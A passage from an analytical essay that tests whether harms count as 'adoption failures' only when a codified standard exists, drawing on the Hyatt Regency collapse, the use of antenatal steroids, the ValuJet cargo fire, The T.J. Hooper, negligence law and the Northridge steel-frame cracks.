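Each walkway rested on hollow steel box beams that hung from the roof on steel rods. The rods passed through holes near the ends of the beams, and a nut and washer underneath each beam held it up. In the drawings that the city approved, each rod ran unbroken from the roof through the fourth-floor and second-floor beams. During construction, Havens Steel, which made the steel parts, proposed using two sets of rods, one running from the roof to the fourth-floor beams and the other hanging the second-floor beams from the fourth-floor beams.

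The change did not affect the total load on the upper rods, but it greatly increased the load on the nuts under the fourth-floor beams. When two people hang from the same rope, each has to grip hard enough to hold their own weight. If the lower one holds the upper one's ankles instead, the upper one's hands have to bear the weight of both.

On the drawings, a typical walkway span weighed about 16,500 pounds and had to carry another 24,100 pounds of people, at 100 pounds per square foot. Each connection between a beam and a rod had to take half of the 40,600-pound total, or 20,300 pounds. With the new arrangement, a fourth-floor connection also had to take the load from the walkway below, which raised its design load to about 40,700 pounds.

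The city's code also required a margin of safety. Its rules for steel came from an American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC) specification, and the lowest safety factor that could have applied was 1.67. A fourth-floor connection that met the code should therefore have held at least 1.67 × 40,700, or about 68,000 pounds, before failing. To find out how much the real connections could hold, Marshall and colleagues loaded copies until they failed and tested pieces of the wreckage.

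| Pounds per connection | Unbroken rods, as first drawn | Two sets of rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 20,300 | 40,700 |
| Least strength expected under the code | 33,900 | 68,000 |
| Average strength estimated from tests | 20,500 | 18,600 |
| Greatest load at the time of the collapse | 11,500 | 21,400 |

The figure for the load as built includes the weight of 63 people on the two walkways, a number the investigators estimated from a television crew's videotape shot minutes before the collapse. The figure for unbroken rods is the largest load that any second-floor connection was carrying that evening. At two of the six fourth-floor connections, the estimated strength was less than the load from the empty walkways. When one connection failed, the others had no spare strength to carry its load.

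An investigator could have explained the collapse without consulting the code. The change doubled the load on the connections, and they were too weak for it. But the investigator would have needed the code to decide how strong they ought to have been. The connection as first drawn could have held almost twice the load of that evening, so the walkways would probably have survived the party if Havens had not changed the rods. Without a code, an engineer might have called that design adequate, but it had only about 60% of the strength the code required. The third-floor walkway, which hung separately, had about 53%. These two judgments cannot come from hindsight, because the original design was never built and the third-floor walkway did not fall.

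The dates also fit the precondition claim. The city's code dated from 1977 and the AISC specification from 1969, both before the architects issued the main drawings in 1978 and Havens drew the new rod arrangement in early 1979.

The code was less exact about the connection. The AISC's manual of standard connections did not include this type, and its rules on concentrated loads were not written for a rod that pulled on the beam away from its vertical walls. Marshall and colleagues concluded that the connection did not satisfy the "intent" of the rules. Engineers commonly put a steel plate under such a load to spread it, but this connection had none. The code therefore set the strength the connection needed, and ordinary engineering practice showed how to achieve it.

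A state commission heard 27 days of evidence on who should have checked the connection, and the case then went to the courts. *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors*, the Missouri Court of Appeals decision by Smith (1988), describes how neither of the two companies involved did the check. Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, testified that he had meant Havens to design the connection. Havens took his drawing to be a finished design. Both Havens and Duncan's firm had engineers who could have done the necessary calculations, but nobody did them. When a technician asked Duncan about the change to the rods, he replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". The firm later accepted a fee to check all the steel around the lobby and reported that the walkways were satisfactory, although it had checked only the roof.

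The engineers did not dispute that the connections fell short of the city's code, but they denied responsibility for them. Jack Gillum, Duncan's superior, had put his professional seal on the drawings, and argued that by custom he could rely on the fabricator to design the connections. *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (Rechtien, 2014), an article for structural engineers, explains that the court rejected this argument because the state's licensing law made Gillum responsible for the whole engineering project. The court also held it against the engineers that their firm's own procedures called for a detailed check of connections like these. The state revoked both men's licences and the firm's.

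The Hyatt case therefore supports the claim only in part. The building code set the required strength, but the licensing law imposed the duty to ensure it. The firm's internal rule, though not a consensus standard, was further evidence that the engineers had fallen short. The case also shows that engineers can be blamed for faults that didn't cause the harm. The rods hanging from the roof were weaker than the code required too, and the engineers objected that these rods hadn't failed. The court replied that this didn't matter because the disciplinary case concerned their conduct. But it would matter to an investigator looking for adoption failures, because stronger rods would not have kept the walkways up.

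### Measuring missed care against 439 indicators

Researchers can also use a written standard to count how often people leave precautions out, as they did with the African guidelines for childhood illness. To calculate a rate, they must first decide which occasions count and what should have happened on each. Schuster, McGlynn and Brook (1998), in *How Good Is the Quality of Health Care in the United States?*, averaged separate studies and estimated that Americans received about 50% of recommended preventive care, 70% of recommended care for acute illness and 60% for chronic illness. These estimates are rough because the studies measured different things.

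*The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States* (McGlynn, Asch and colleagues, 2003) applied a single list of 439 indicators to one large sample. An indicator is a specific piece of care that a certain kind of patient should receive, such as a flu vaccination for people aged 65 or over. Some indicators instead concerned care that doctors should avoid, such as prolonged bed rest for back pain. To build the list, doctors at RAND, a research institute, reviewed national guidelines and the medical literature for 30 conditions and for preventive care, and proposed indicators. Four panels of nine experts, nominated by medical specialty societies, then rated every indicator's validity from 1 to 9, and the researchers kept those with a median rating of 7 or more.

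The researchers telephoned adults in 12 metropolitan areas between October 1998 and August 2000 and asked for permission to copy their medical records for the previous two years. They obtained at least one record for each of 6,712 people. Twenty nurses, trained for two weeks, noted from the records which indicators applied to each patient and whether the patient had received the care. When the researchers had a sample of the records checked again, the two sets of scores agreed well. Such agreement would be hard to get if each nurse had used their own idea of good care.

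The score was the number of times patients received recommended care divided by the 98,649 times an indicator applied. Any one of a patient's doctors could satisfy the flu vaccination indicator, but the researchers counted the recording of smoking habits separately for each doctor. Overall, patients received 54.9% of recommended care. The scores for preventive, acute and chronic care were all within two percentage points of that, but scores for individual conditions varied much more. Patients with cataracts received 79% of recommended care and those with alcohol dependence 11%. Only 61% of suitable heart attack patients received aspirin, which trials have found to cut deaths from vascular causes by 15%. Doctors left out recommended care much more often than they gave care that the indicators advised against.

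The 6,712 patients behind these numbers were only 37% of the eligible adults. They tended to be older, richer and better educated than the people who did not take part, and they used more health care. McGlynn and colleagues adjusted for this but could not be sure which way any remaining bias ran, though they suspected that it might hide some of the missed care. All the patients lived in metropolitan areas, so the results may not hold for rural areas.

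Medical records can also make care look worse than it was, because doctors don't write everything down. Only 15% of the elderly patients had a flu vaccination in their records, but 85% said they had received one. The researchers used patients' accounts to correct the scores for 22 indicators, including this one. Earlier comparisons of methods led them to think a different way of collecting the data might have raised the scores by up to ten percentage points. Even then, patients would have missed about a third of recommended care.

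Strictly, the 45% that patients did not receive is a count of unapplied precautions, not of adoption failures. An adoption failure requires a harm, and many people who miss a flu vaccination don't catch flu that winter. McGlynn and colleagues measured what doctors did because doctors control that most directly, and drew on other research for the consequences. They cite an estimate that proper use of the pneumonia vaccine could prevent nearly 10,000 deaths a year. About 36% of the elderly patients in their study had neither received that vaccine nor been offered it. A researcher can use the indicators to measure how often precautions were missing, but needs evidence about the precautions' effects to link their absence to deaths.

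The timing of the list weakens the study as evidence that nobody can identify unapplied precautions without codified consensus practice. RAND published the volumes containing the final indicators in 2000, when doctors had already given much of the care that the study assessed. Many indicators restated guidelines that doctors could have read earlier, but the researchers also drew on the medical literature, and they did not report separate results for indicators that had no guideline behind them. The list protected the study from hindsight because the same definitions applied to every patient, whether or not that patient later fell ill. This required the researchers to settle the list before they scored the records, but not before the doctors saw the patients.

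Blaming a doctor is different, because it would be unfair to hold anyone to a list that did not yet exist. A doctor who did not give aspirin after a heart attack in 1998 could reasonably say that she had never seen RAND's indicators, but it would have been harder for her to claim that she had not heard of using aspirin this way.

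## Precautions that were known before any rule required them

The claim that an adoption failure requires a codified standard would be hard to defend if people had known for years about a precaution that worked, could have used it, and didn't, all before any code required it. Obstetrics and aviation each have a well-documented case that seems to fit. Courts have also had to judge people who omitted a precaution that no rule required, so lawyers have had to work out what to use in place of a code.

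### Steroids before a preterm birth

Babies born many weeks early often struggle to breathe because their lungs are immature, a condition called respiratory distress syndrome. In the 1960s, about half of the babies diagnosed with it died. The review *Glucocorticoids in pregnancy* describes how Graham Liggins, a doctor studying the start of labour in sheep, came across a way to prevent it. When he gave pregnant ewes glucocorticoids, a type of steroid hormone, they went into labour early. Some of the lambs survived at an age when they would normally have died, because their lungs could inflate.

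Liggins and Ross Howie, a specialist in newborn babies, then tried the steroid betamethasone on women. They enrolled 282 mothers who were expecting to deliver before 37 weeks and randomly assigned each to injections of the drug or of salt water. Their 1972 report covered planned and unplanned early births. In the unplanned ones, 3.2% of the babies whose mothers got the drug died soon after birth, compared with 15% of the others.

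One trial of this size left room for doubt. Some of its data suggested that the drug might endanger the fetus when the mother had high blood pressure, and nobody could yet know how the children would develop. But according to OBG Management (2002), a journal for obstetricians, researchers had completed 17 randomised trials by 1994, most of which showed similar gains in survival. The later trials did not confirm the danger with high blood pressure. Researchers who followed some of the children to age 12 found no harm to their movement, language or schoolwork.

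In 1990, Crowley and colleagues pooled 12 trials of corticosteroids for fetal maturation and found fewer deaths, breathing problems and brain haemorrhages among the treated babies. *Effect of Corticosteroids for Fetal Maturation on Perinatal Outcomes* (1994), a statement sponsored by the US National Institutes of Health, cites a pooled analysis of 15 trials that gives an odds ratio of 0.6 for newborn death, with a likely range of 0.5 to 0.8. At that ratio, if 20 of every 100 untreated babies would die, about 13 of every 100 treated babies would.

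Even so, reports from about 500 perinatal centres, which specialise in difficult births and newborn care, showed that only 12% to 18% of women who had babies weighing 501 to 1,500 grams had been given steroids. Some women reached a hospital too late or had no access to prenatal care. Many obstetricians doubted that the drugs worked in every group of patients, or feared complications such as infection. The National Library of Medicine's *Current Bibliographies in Medicine* adds that some wondered whether steroids were still necessary after the arrival of artificial surfactant, a substance that doctors put into a newborn's lungs to keep them open. *OBG Management* also blamed obstetricians' general conservatism.

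The NIH held a conference from 28 February to 2 March 1994 to settle these doubts. The panel included members of the public but no federal employees or advocates of the treatment. After a day and a half of presentations and discussion, it concluded that, with few exceptions, women at risk of delivering between 24 and 34 weeks should receive steroids. It specified the doses, such as two injections of 12 milligrams of betamethasone 24 hours apart. It also found that the benefits added to those of surfactant, and that the treatment saved money. It found the evidence insufficient for babies over 34 weeks and for mothers with diabetes or high blood pressure, though it thought treating those mothers might be reasonable.

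The statement probably counts as codified consensus practice, although it was an independent report and not government policy. An expert panel wrote it by an established procedure, and a hospital could check its records against it.

Use of antenatal corticosteroids rose quickly. After the statement, up to 60% of preterm babies in many areas had been exposed to them, according to MDedge, a medical news site. *Actuarial survival of a large Canadian cohort of preterm infants* reports exposure of about 70% among babies under 1,500 grams in Canadian intensive care units in 1996 and 1997. De Nisi, Berti and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of neonatal intensive care*, reported 74% for 2004 in the Vermont Oxford Network, an international group of newborn units. *Exposure to any antenatal corticosteroids and outcomes in preterm infants* found 69.4% among 117,941 American babies born between 2009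 and 2013.

These figures count different groups of babies, so they do not form a precise trend. Use may also have been growing before 1994, because Crowley's group had published its analysis four years earlier, so nobody can credit the panel with the whole increase. If the panel did cause much of it, that is a good reason to write such statements early. It would also suggest that many obstetricians already had the treatment and mainly needed prompting to use it.

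The precondition claim, that there can be no adoption failure without a code, has strange implications for the years before the conference. Suppose two women went into labour at 28 weeks in the same American hospital, one in January 1994 and one that April. Neither received steroids, and both babies died of respiratory distress. Under the precondition claim, only the April death can be an adoption failure. Yet the drug, the dose and the trials were the same in both months, because the panel had mostly judged evidence that others had already published. It is debatable whether doctors knew that steroids worked in 1972, when there was one small trial, or only by 1990, when there were a dozen, but it is hard to argue that they did not know until March 1994.

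The label has a limit when applied to one baby. In the example of 100 babies, 20 die without steroids and 13 die with them, so the drug would have saved about seven of the 20, but no doctor can tell which seven. An investigator can say with confidence that not giving the drug caused deaths across the country, but not that it caused a particular baby's death, and the NIH statement could not change that.

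### Where the treatment did harm

Use in poorer countries stayed far lower. *Antenatal corticosteroids trial in preterm births to increase neonatal survival* cites an estimate that in 2000 only about 5% of mothers of preterm babies received steroids in the 42 countries that accounted for 90% of the world's child deaths. This looked like an enormous adoption failure, and from 2012 international bodies campaigned for wider use. However, the earlier trials had taken place in hospitals with intensive care for newborns, and many of these mothers could not reach such care.

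The Antenatal Corticosteroids Trial (ACT) tested a programme to spread the treatment at every level of care, including small clinics. *Antenatal corticosteroids for women at risk of imminent preterm birth* (Vogel, Oladapo and colleagues, 2017) describes its design. The investigators divided parts of Argentina, Guatemala, India, Kenya, Pakistan and Zambia into 101 clusters, with nearly 100,000 live births in total. In some clusters they supplied the drug and trained staff to recognise women at risk, estimate how far along the pregnancy was and give the injections. In the others, care continued as before. Few mothers knew the exact age of the pregnancy, so the investigators used the smallest 5% of babies by weight as a stand-in for preterm ones.

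The programme increased use of the steroids. Among mothers of the smallest babies, 45% received them in the programme clusters and 10% elsewhere. But those babies were about as likely to die in both groups, and only 16% of the women who received steroids had one of the smallest babies. Across all births, newborn deaths were 12% higher in the programme clusters. *Antenatal Corticosteroids* (Hodgins, 2018) puts the excess at more than 150 deaths, mainly among bigger babies who were probably born at or near full term. In the two African countries, the risk of possible severe bacterial infection in newborns almost doubled.

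The World Health Organization responded in 2015 by setting conditions for using the drugs safely. Staff must date the pregnancy accurately, judge that birth is likely within a week, rule out infection in the mother, and be able to care for the mother and a preterm baby. A survey indicated that health services in seven African countries were not meeting these conditions consistently, and Hodgins argued that promotion of the drugs in poorer countries should stop until there was better evidence.

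*Antenatal dexamethasone for early preterm birth in low-resource countries* (2020) reports a trial in 29 larger hospitals in Bangladesh, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan. The trial gave 2,852 women who were between 26 and 34 weeks pregnant either the steroid dexamethasone or a placebo. In the steroid group 19.6% of newborns died, compared with 23.5% in the placebo group, or about one death fewer for every 26 babies. The monitors stopped the trial early because the benefit was clear. *The World Health Organization Antenatal CorTicosteroids for Improving Outcomes in preterm Newborns* describes another trial, which the WHO started because it was still uncertain whether steroids help babies between 34 and 37 weeks in such hospitals.

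Researchers therefore knew only that steroids before a preterm birth worked when staff had dated the pregnancy accurately, the woman was about to deliver well before term, and the hospital could look after the baby. In 2005 a researcher could fairly have called the absence of steroids in a well-equipped city hospital an adoption failure, but she would have had no good grounds for saying the same about a village clinic in Zambia, even with excellent evidence from rich countries.

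This gives some support to the precondition claim, because campaigners did mistake evidence from one setting for knowledge about another. But correcting that mistake required a trial in the right setting. If a committee had written the treatment into a standard for village clinics in 2005 without such a trial, it would have made the same mistake with more authority.

### Fire in the hold

Until the late 1990s, American airworthiness rules divided the cargo holds of airliners into classes. A class C hold had to have a smoke or fire detector that warned the pilots and a built-in system for putting out or suppressing a fire. A class D hold needed neither, according to the FAA (2022). Designers made it small and limited the air that could enter, so that a fire would run short of oxygen and stay harmless until the aircraft landed.

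In 1984 the FAA proposed a tougher fire test for the linings of cargo holds. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, replied that a fire should never burn in an aircraft without the crew's knowledge, and asked for detectors in class D holds. The FAA's final rule of 1986 toughened the test and limited the size of the holds, but did not require detectors.

On 3 February 1988 an American Airlines jet was approaching Nashville when a flight attendant and an off-duty first officer warned the cockpit of smoke in the cabin. The floor over the middle hold had become hot and soft. A hydrogen peroxide solution, shipped in poor packaging and not identified as hazardous, had leaked and started a fire. Hydrogen peroxide is an oxidiser, a chemical that gives off oxygen, so the fire could keep burning in a hold designed to starve fires of oxygen. The aircraft landed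 and all 126 people on board got out safely.

That October the NTSB recommended that the FAA require detectors and extinguishing systems in all class D holds. The NTSB's *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997) describes the long exchange that followed. The FAA first considered a rule for the larger holds, but in August 1993 it decided against any rule because the benefits did not justify the compliance cost of more than $350 million under the executive order then governing new regulations. It also argued that the equipment would do little against the very severe fires that illegal shipments of oxidisers cause. Two months later the board closed the two recommendations as "Unacceptable Action".

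On 11 May 1996 ValuJet flight 592 took off from Miami with five boxes of oxygen generators in its forward class D hold. These canisters produce oxygen for passengers' masks through a chemical reaction that makes them very hot. SabreTech, a maintenance company, had removed them from other ValuJet aircraft and packed them for shipping without making them safe. About six minutes after take-off the cockpit recorder picked up a strange sound, soon followed by shouts of "fire" from the cabin. Less than four minutes after the sound, the aircraft crashed into the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board.

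The sound was probably a tyre bursting in the hold. In the investigators' later fire tests, a tyre burst 16 minutes after the first generator went off. If the fire on board grew at the same pace, it began about ten minutes before take-off, and a smoke detector would most likely have kept the aircraft on the ground. The investigators warned that their test did not exactly reproduce conditions in the hold, but they concluded that even if the fire had started in the air, a detector would have given the pilots more time to land. They were less sure about extinguishing systems, which might not have put out so fierce a fire but would at least have slowed it.

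The NTSB listed the probable causes as SabreTech's failure to prepare and label the generators properly, ValuJet's failure to supervise its contractors, and the FAA's failure to require detection and suppression systems in class D holds. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the head of the FAA, the board wrote that flight 592 would probably not have crashed if the FAA had done what the board recommended in 1988, and called the FAA's inaction "causal to this accident".

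A defender of the precondition claim can accept part of this. Written rules already governed hazardous cargo, so an investigator could call the packing of the generators an adoption failure without departing from the claim. But the missing smoke detectors broke no rule, because the code covered detectors in cargo holds and exempted class D holds. If only codified consensus practice can justify the label, nobody can apply it to the FAA's decision to exempt those holds.

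Yet the detectors meet the definition of a known and available precaution fairly well. Class C holds already had to have them, the accident board had recommended them in writing, and the FAA had studied them and estimated their price. The FAA reasonably doubted whether extinguishers would work against an oxidiser fire, and the board partly shared that doubt after the crash. The doubt applied much less to detectors, which only had to give a warning.

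Cost is harder to dismiss. If the rule had prevented this crash and no other, it would have cost more than $3 million for each person on board. An official who expected very few such fires could have thought the money would save more lives elsewhere. The definition of an adoption failure doesn't settle whether that official was wrong, since a precaution can be known, available and too expensive. To show that leaving out the precaution was also a mistake, an investigator would have to show that the official's estimate of the risk was unreasonable in 1993.

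Within two weeks of the crash, a federal agency had temporarily banned oxygen generators as cargo on passenger aircraft. The FAA proposed the rule on detection and suppression in June 1997 and made it final in February 1998. The NTSB's *Airplane Cargo Compartment Fires* gives early 2001 as the deadline for refitting existing aircraft. Detectors had improved little since 1993, but the crash had shown that the risk was larger than the FAA had assumed and had drawn the press and the public into the debate.

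### Tugs without radios

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* left Norfolk, Virginia, for New York, each towing three barges of coal. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, a harbour of refuge, around midnight on 8 March in fair weather. The next day a gale caught them off New Jersey, and the last barge in each tow sank. The owners of the coal claimed against the barges, and the barges' owner claimed against the tugs for the loss of the barges and the coal.

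The weather bureau broadcast forecasts by radio from Arlington at ten each morning and evening. That morning's forecast predicted increasing winds. One master who received much the same report put in at the breakwater in the afternoon, and three other tows followed him. The evening forecast, broadcast about two hours before the two tugs passed the breakwater, predicted worse weather. Neither tug received it. The masters had their own radio sets on board, partly as toys, but neither set was working.

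The Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) held the tugs liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a suitable radio set cost little, worked reliably if maintained, and gave tugs warnings they could not get any other way. Tugs towing heavy barges on long lines especially needed one because they could not manoeuvre out of trouble. The master of the *Montrose* had testified that he would have sought shelter if he had heard the evening forecast. The barges were also at fault, since they leaked and their pumps had failed, so each tug had to pay half the damages for its lost barge.

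The owner could argue that hardly anyone in the trade did better, since only one company supplied its tugs with receiving sets and the others relied on their crews. Hand replied that what a trade usually does is evidence of what is prudent, but that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Courts must decide what care requires, and some precautions are so plainly necessary that omitting them is inexcusable even if everyone else omits them. He did not need to go that far in this case, because some companies had radios and others did not, so the owner had no settled custom to rely on.

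A statute about ships' radios did exist, but it covered transmitters for calling for help, and Hand set it aside as irrelevant. His opinion therefore contradicts the idea that only a written rule can show what someone should have done. He relied on the price and reliability of radio receivers in 1928, the text of the forecasts, and the conduct of four masters who had sheltered before anyone knew how bad the storm would be. Nobody had to reconstruct these facts afterwards. American courts still cite the case, and some have added that even formal industry standards do not settle whether someone was negligent.

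### Why doctors are often judged differently

In malpractice cases, American courts have traditionally accepted the custom of the profession as the standard of care, the level of caution the law expects. A patient usually needs an expert witness to testify that other doctors would have acted differently. Judges have been willing to decide for themselves whether a tug needs a radio, but much less confident about second-guessing a treatment.

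*Helling v. Carey*, a 1974 decision of the Washington Supreme Court, is the famous exception. Glaucoma, a disease in which pressure in the eye can destroy sight, is rare before 40, so eye specialists in the state did not routinely test younger patients for it. A young woman lost much of her vision before her doctors tested her. The court held them negligent even though they had followed the custom, because the pressure test was simple, inexpensive and harmless.

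*Helling* resembles *The T.J. Hooper*, but its reasoning is shakier. By the figure the court used, glaucoma affected about one person in 25,000 in the patient's age group. To find that person, doctors would have to test everyone else too, and some healthy people would get an abnormal result and need further examination. The judges saw one patient who had gone blind and a test that would have caught the disease, and hindsight misleads people most easily in that position. Few courts elsewhere followed *Helling*, although many states have since begun to ask what a reasonable doctor would do, with custom as strong evidence.

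In 1990, at least four in five very small babies went without steroid treatment, so an obstetrician who withheld it was following normal practice. If a patient had sued, deference to custom would probably have protected the doctor, even though the pooled trials had been published. That may be fair to the doctor, but American obstetrics was still failing to apply a known precaution.

Malpractice law also doesn't support the claim that an adoption failure requires a codified standard, because custom can serve as the standard without being codified. A surgeon who omits a step that every other surgeon takes can be liable even if nobody has written it down. Judges in these cases require a standard that existed before the injury, but they let witnesses describe it.

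### What a producer could have known

Under a 1985 European directive on defective products, an injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the producer was careless. The producer can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed when it put the product on the market.

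The European Court of Justice considered whose knowledge counts in a dispute between the European Commission and Britain. The British statute asked whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The Commission objected that this made the test one of ordinary care in the industry, so a company could defend itself by pointing to the usual precautions.

In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice agreed with the Commission that the safety standards in use in an industry do not settle whether the defence applies. It held that the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge at the time, whether or not the producer had it, but that this knowledge must also have been accessible. The court's adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, contrasted research published in a widely read journal with a study published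 only in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria. Britain won the case because the Commission had not shown that British courts would misread their own statute.

This test resembles the definition of a knowledge gap more closely than anything in malpractice law does. A producer who never read the relevant paper is in the same position as the gardener who never heard of the treatment sold in shops. The defence, however, concerns knowledge of the defect, not of a cure. If a company knew that its vaccine harmed a few patients and nobody knew how to prevent it, the harm would come from a knowledge gap as defined here, but the company could not use the defence.

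Directive 2024/2853 replaces the old law for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It extends the rules to software, including AI systems. It keeps the defence largely unchanged but allows member states to withhold it in some circumstances. If the manufacturer still controls the product after sale, for instance by supplying updates, knowledge that becomes available during that time now counts as well.

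### What is reasonably practicable

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires British employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". This duty applies before anyone gets hurt and is enforceable without a more detailed rule. The law firm CMS describes a company that was fined after admitting two pollution charges and a failure to protect people outside its workforce as the Act requires.

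The courts had explained the phrase in 1949, in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, after a miner died when an unsupported section of roadway collapsed. Whoever has the duty must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble of reducing it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose a factory buys a new kind of press, and a guard for it would cost £12,000. If the owner values the injuries the guard would prevent at £10,000, a plain comparison of costs and benefits would excuse him from buying it. The British test would probably not, because the cost is only slightly higher than the benefit. If the guard cost £500,000, he would have a good defence. In court, he would have to prove that he could not reasonably have done more.

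When the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), recognises an established good practice for a hazard, it normally expects employers to follow it and doesn't ask them to weigh its cost against the risk. Most recognised good practice is in official codes and guidance, but the HSE also accepts unwritten practice if a whole sector has clearly adopted it. For a new technology with no good practice, employers have to identify the hazards, list the possible precautions, and compare each one's cost with the risk it would remove.

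A code therefore works as a shortcut in this system. Without one, an employer still has the duty but has a harder task, and an inspector has to judge the employer's reasoning instead of checking off requirements. The FAA's decision about cargo holds might have been different under this test. The FAA had to ask whether benefits exceeded costs, while a British employer has to show that the costs far exceeded the benefits.

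### The defender's reply

A defender of the precondition claim can answer that all these verdicts were easy only in hindsight. That is a fair reply to *Helling*, but a much weaker one to the steroid case. The NIH compared how often American obstetricians used the drug with the results of randomised trials, and the estimate of how many babies would die without it also came from randomised patients. Because the verdict rested on this evidence rather than on a single shocking death, hindsight had little effect on it.

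The NTSB made its recommendation eight years before the ValuJet crash and recorded its disagreement with the FAA in 1993, so it did not invent the precaution in retrospect. But hindsight probably does exaggerate how prominent the recommendation was. The NTSB added cargo-hold fires to its "Most Wanted" list of the safety issues it considers most critical only in May 1997, a year after the crash. Judging by the numbering of its recommendations, it issued at least 128 on aviation in 1988 alone. An FAA official in 1995 knew about the detectors, but also knew about many other issues that someone considered urgent.

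The defender could also reply that the fault was in the code and that nobody failed to adopt anything, because ValuJet and its crew used a hold that met the rules, while the FAA kept a bad rule in place. The NTSB did not fault ValuJet for the missing detectors. But the FAA's failure to require a precaution that it knew of and could have required was itself an adoption failure. No code obliged the FAA to write that rule, and the written order on costs and benefits weighed against doing so. The reply therefore shifts responsibility to the FAA but concedes that an adoption failure can occur without a codified standard.

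It fits the other cases badly. Obstetricians did not need a panel's permission to prescribe steroids, and some had been doing it for years. The owner of the *Hooper* could have bought a working radio without waiting for Congress to extend the law on transmitters.

The claim that an adoption failure requires a codified standard can be about what the failure was, what an investigator may say about it, or whom people may blame. How much of the claim holds up depends on which of these is meant. The steroid case rules out the first, because the cause of a baby's death would then depend on when a conference recommended steroids.

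The claim is right that investigators need evidence from before the event to call a failure an adoption failure. In these cases, though, that evidence came from pooled trials, a written recommendation with a cost estimate, and the decisions of other tug masters on the same afternoon, not from a codified standard. The ACT results show that the evidence must also come from a setting like the one where the harm occurred. Investigators have to check this even when a code exists.

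The claim is strongest as a rule about blame, but even then it depends on who is being blamed. The ramp agents who loaded flight 592 had to rely on the labels and papers they were given, and the NTSB concluded, in findings that the FAA (2022) reproduces, that they and the crew had not been unreasonable in accepting the shipment. A junior obstetrician in 1985 could point to what her seniors did and to real uncertainty about side effects. The tug owner had no such excuse, because a radio was cheap, he was free to buy one, and everyone in his trade knew the danger of a March gale.

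## Rules that were followed and failed, and rules that were wrong

The steroid and cargo-hold cases show that people can leave out a known precaution without breaching any code. Even where a code exists, compliance with it isn't a reliable test of adoption failure. Under that test, a harm is an adoption failure if the code required the missing precaution, and if everyone followed the code, nobody left out a precaution they knew about. The test gives the wrong label, or none, when the code is incomplete, mistaken or unclear.

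### Steel frames that met the code

On 17 January 1994 an earthquake struck Northridge, in Los Angeles. It damaged old masonry and concrete buildings, as engineers expected a large earthquake to do, but it also cracked modern buildings with welded steel moment frames, which surprised them. The joints between beams and columns in these frames are rigid enough that the building can resist sideways forces without diagonal braces or solid walls.

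Engineers design these frames so that in a strong earthquake the ends of the beams bend permanently and absorb the energy without breaking. Code writers relied on this behavior, so they allowed the frames to have only a fraction of the strength needed to avoid permanent bending.

At Northridge many joints broke with little or no bending. The crack usually started at the weld between a column and the bottom flange of a beam, the flat strip along the beam's lower edge, and sometimes ran right through the column. *A Policy Guide to Steel Moment-Frame Construction* (Hamburger, 2000), a summary of the research programme that Hamburger helped to direct, reports that Los Angeles ordered inspections of nearly 200 buildings. About a third of them had real damage, although early reports claimed damage in almost all of them, because inspectors had often mistaken flaws left by the builders for earthquake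 cracks. About 30 buildings had more than 90% of the real damage. None collapsed, and the fractures killed nobody. But a repair typically cost $10,000 to $20,000 per joint, and one owner demolished a building instead.

The 1988 Uniform Building Code, which western states used, favoured the kind of joint that cracked. Workers welded the beam's two flanges to the column and bolted the web, the upright part between the flanges, to a small plate on the column. The code treated this joint as adequate, but an engineer who wanted another kind had to prove that it would work and design it for 125% of the beam's strength, which Hamburger, in *Welded Steel Moment Resisting Frames*, calls a "penalty factor".

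A person using the code as the test would say that the engineers had applied the required precautions, so the cracks came from a knowledge gap. Some welders had not complied, finishing one side of a joint before starting the other instead of alternating. But *Past Performance of Steel Moment-Frame Buildings in Earthquakes*, a history sponsored by the Federal Emergency Management Agency, concludes that the joint was inherently prone to brittle fracture. It also shows that researchers had been breaking such joints in laboratories for 25 years.

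| Published | Joints tested | What happened | What the researchers concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 24, with 8-inch beams | Most bent well, but many finally broke in or near the welds | Very reliable, but engineers should be careful about applying the results to other sizes |
| 1972–73 | 8, with beams up to 24 inches deep | Four of the five with bolted webs broke abruptly | Excellent overall |
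| 1985 | 8 half-size models for a 47-storey tower | Only two avoided a brittle failure | The tests had verified the design |
| 1987–88 | 18 of several kinds | Only four of the eight typical joints turned more than 0.01 radians before failing | Results were erratic and weld fractures "particularly dangerous" |
| December 1993 | 8, with 21-inch and 24-inch beams | One reached the target of 0.015 radians, and all fractured | The profession should review the joint |

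The target in the last row is a permanent turn of just under one degree. That team had first suggested in 1991 that hidden welding flaws might be causing early fractures. A prominent welding expert replied that it was "wrong and very much out of line" to treat the flaws in the team's specimens as typical of the industry.

Meanwhile, builders had moved further from what the laboratories had tested. To save labour, they used fewer rigid joints, so they needed bigger beams. Before Northridge, no research programme in FEMA's history had tested a beam deeper than 24 inches or heavier than 76 pounds per foot. Many of the fractures were in beams 30 or 36 inches deep, some of which weighed 300 pounds per foot.

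Some people therefore knew that the joint could break. But a failure only counts as an adoption failure if a working precaution was available, and in 1993 nobody had a proven replacement joint for deep beams. Finding one took six years, $12 million and more than 120 full-scale tests. FEMA gave the work to the SAC Joint Venture, a partnership of two engineering organisations and a group of Californian universities.

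The researchers found several weaknesses that made one another worse. The joint concentrated the greatest stress at its weakest point. The welder had to stop and start at the beam's web, which left flaws, and a steel backing bar hid them from inspectors. Since the 1960s builders had used a faster welding method that could cost a third as much as the old one, but its most common electrode produced metal that cracked easily. Steel mills had also begun to make beams stronger than the grade engineers ordered, so some welds were weaker than the beams they held.

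In 1994, before these results were available, an emergency code change withdrew the standard joint and required engineers to show by testing that their own would work. According to Hamburger, this made such frames impractical for new buildings. SAC's 2000 criteria listed approved joints, each valid only within set limits on things such as beam size. In one, the fabricator trims the beam's flanges a short way from the column so that the beam bends there, which protects the weld. Standards bodies later put much of this into their own documents.

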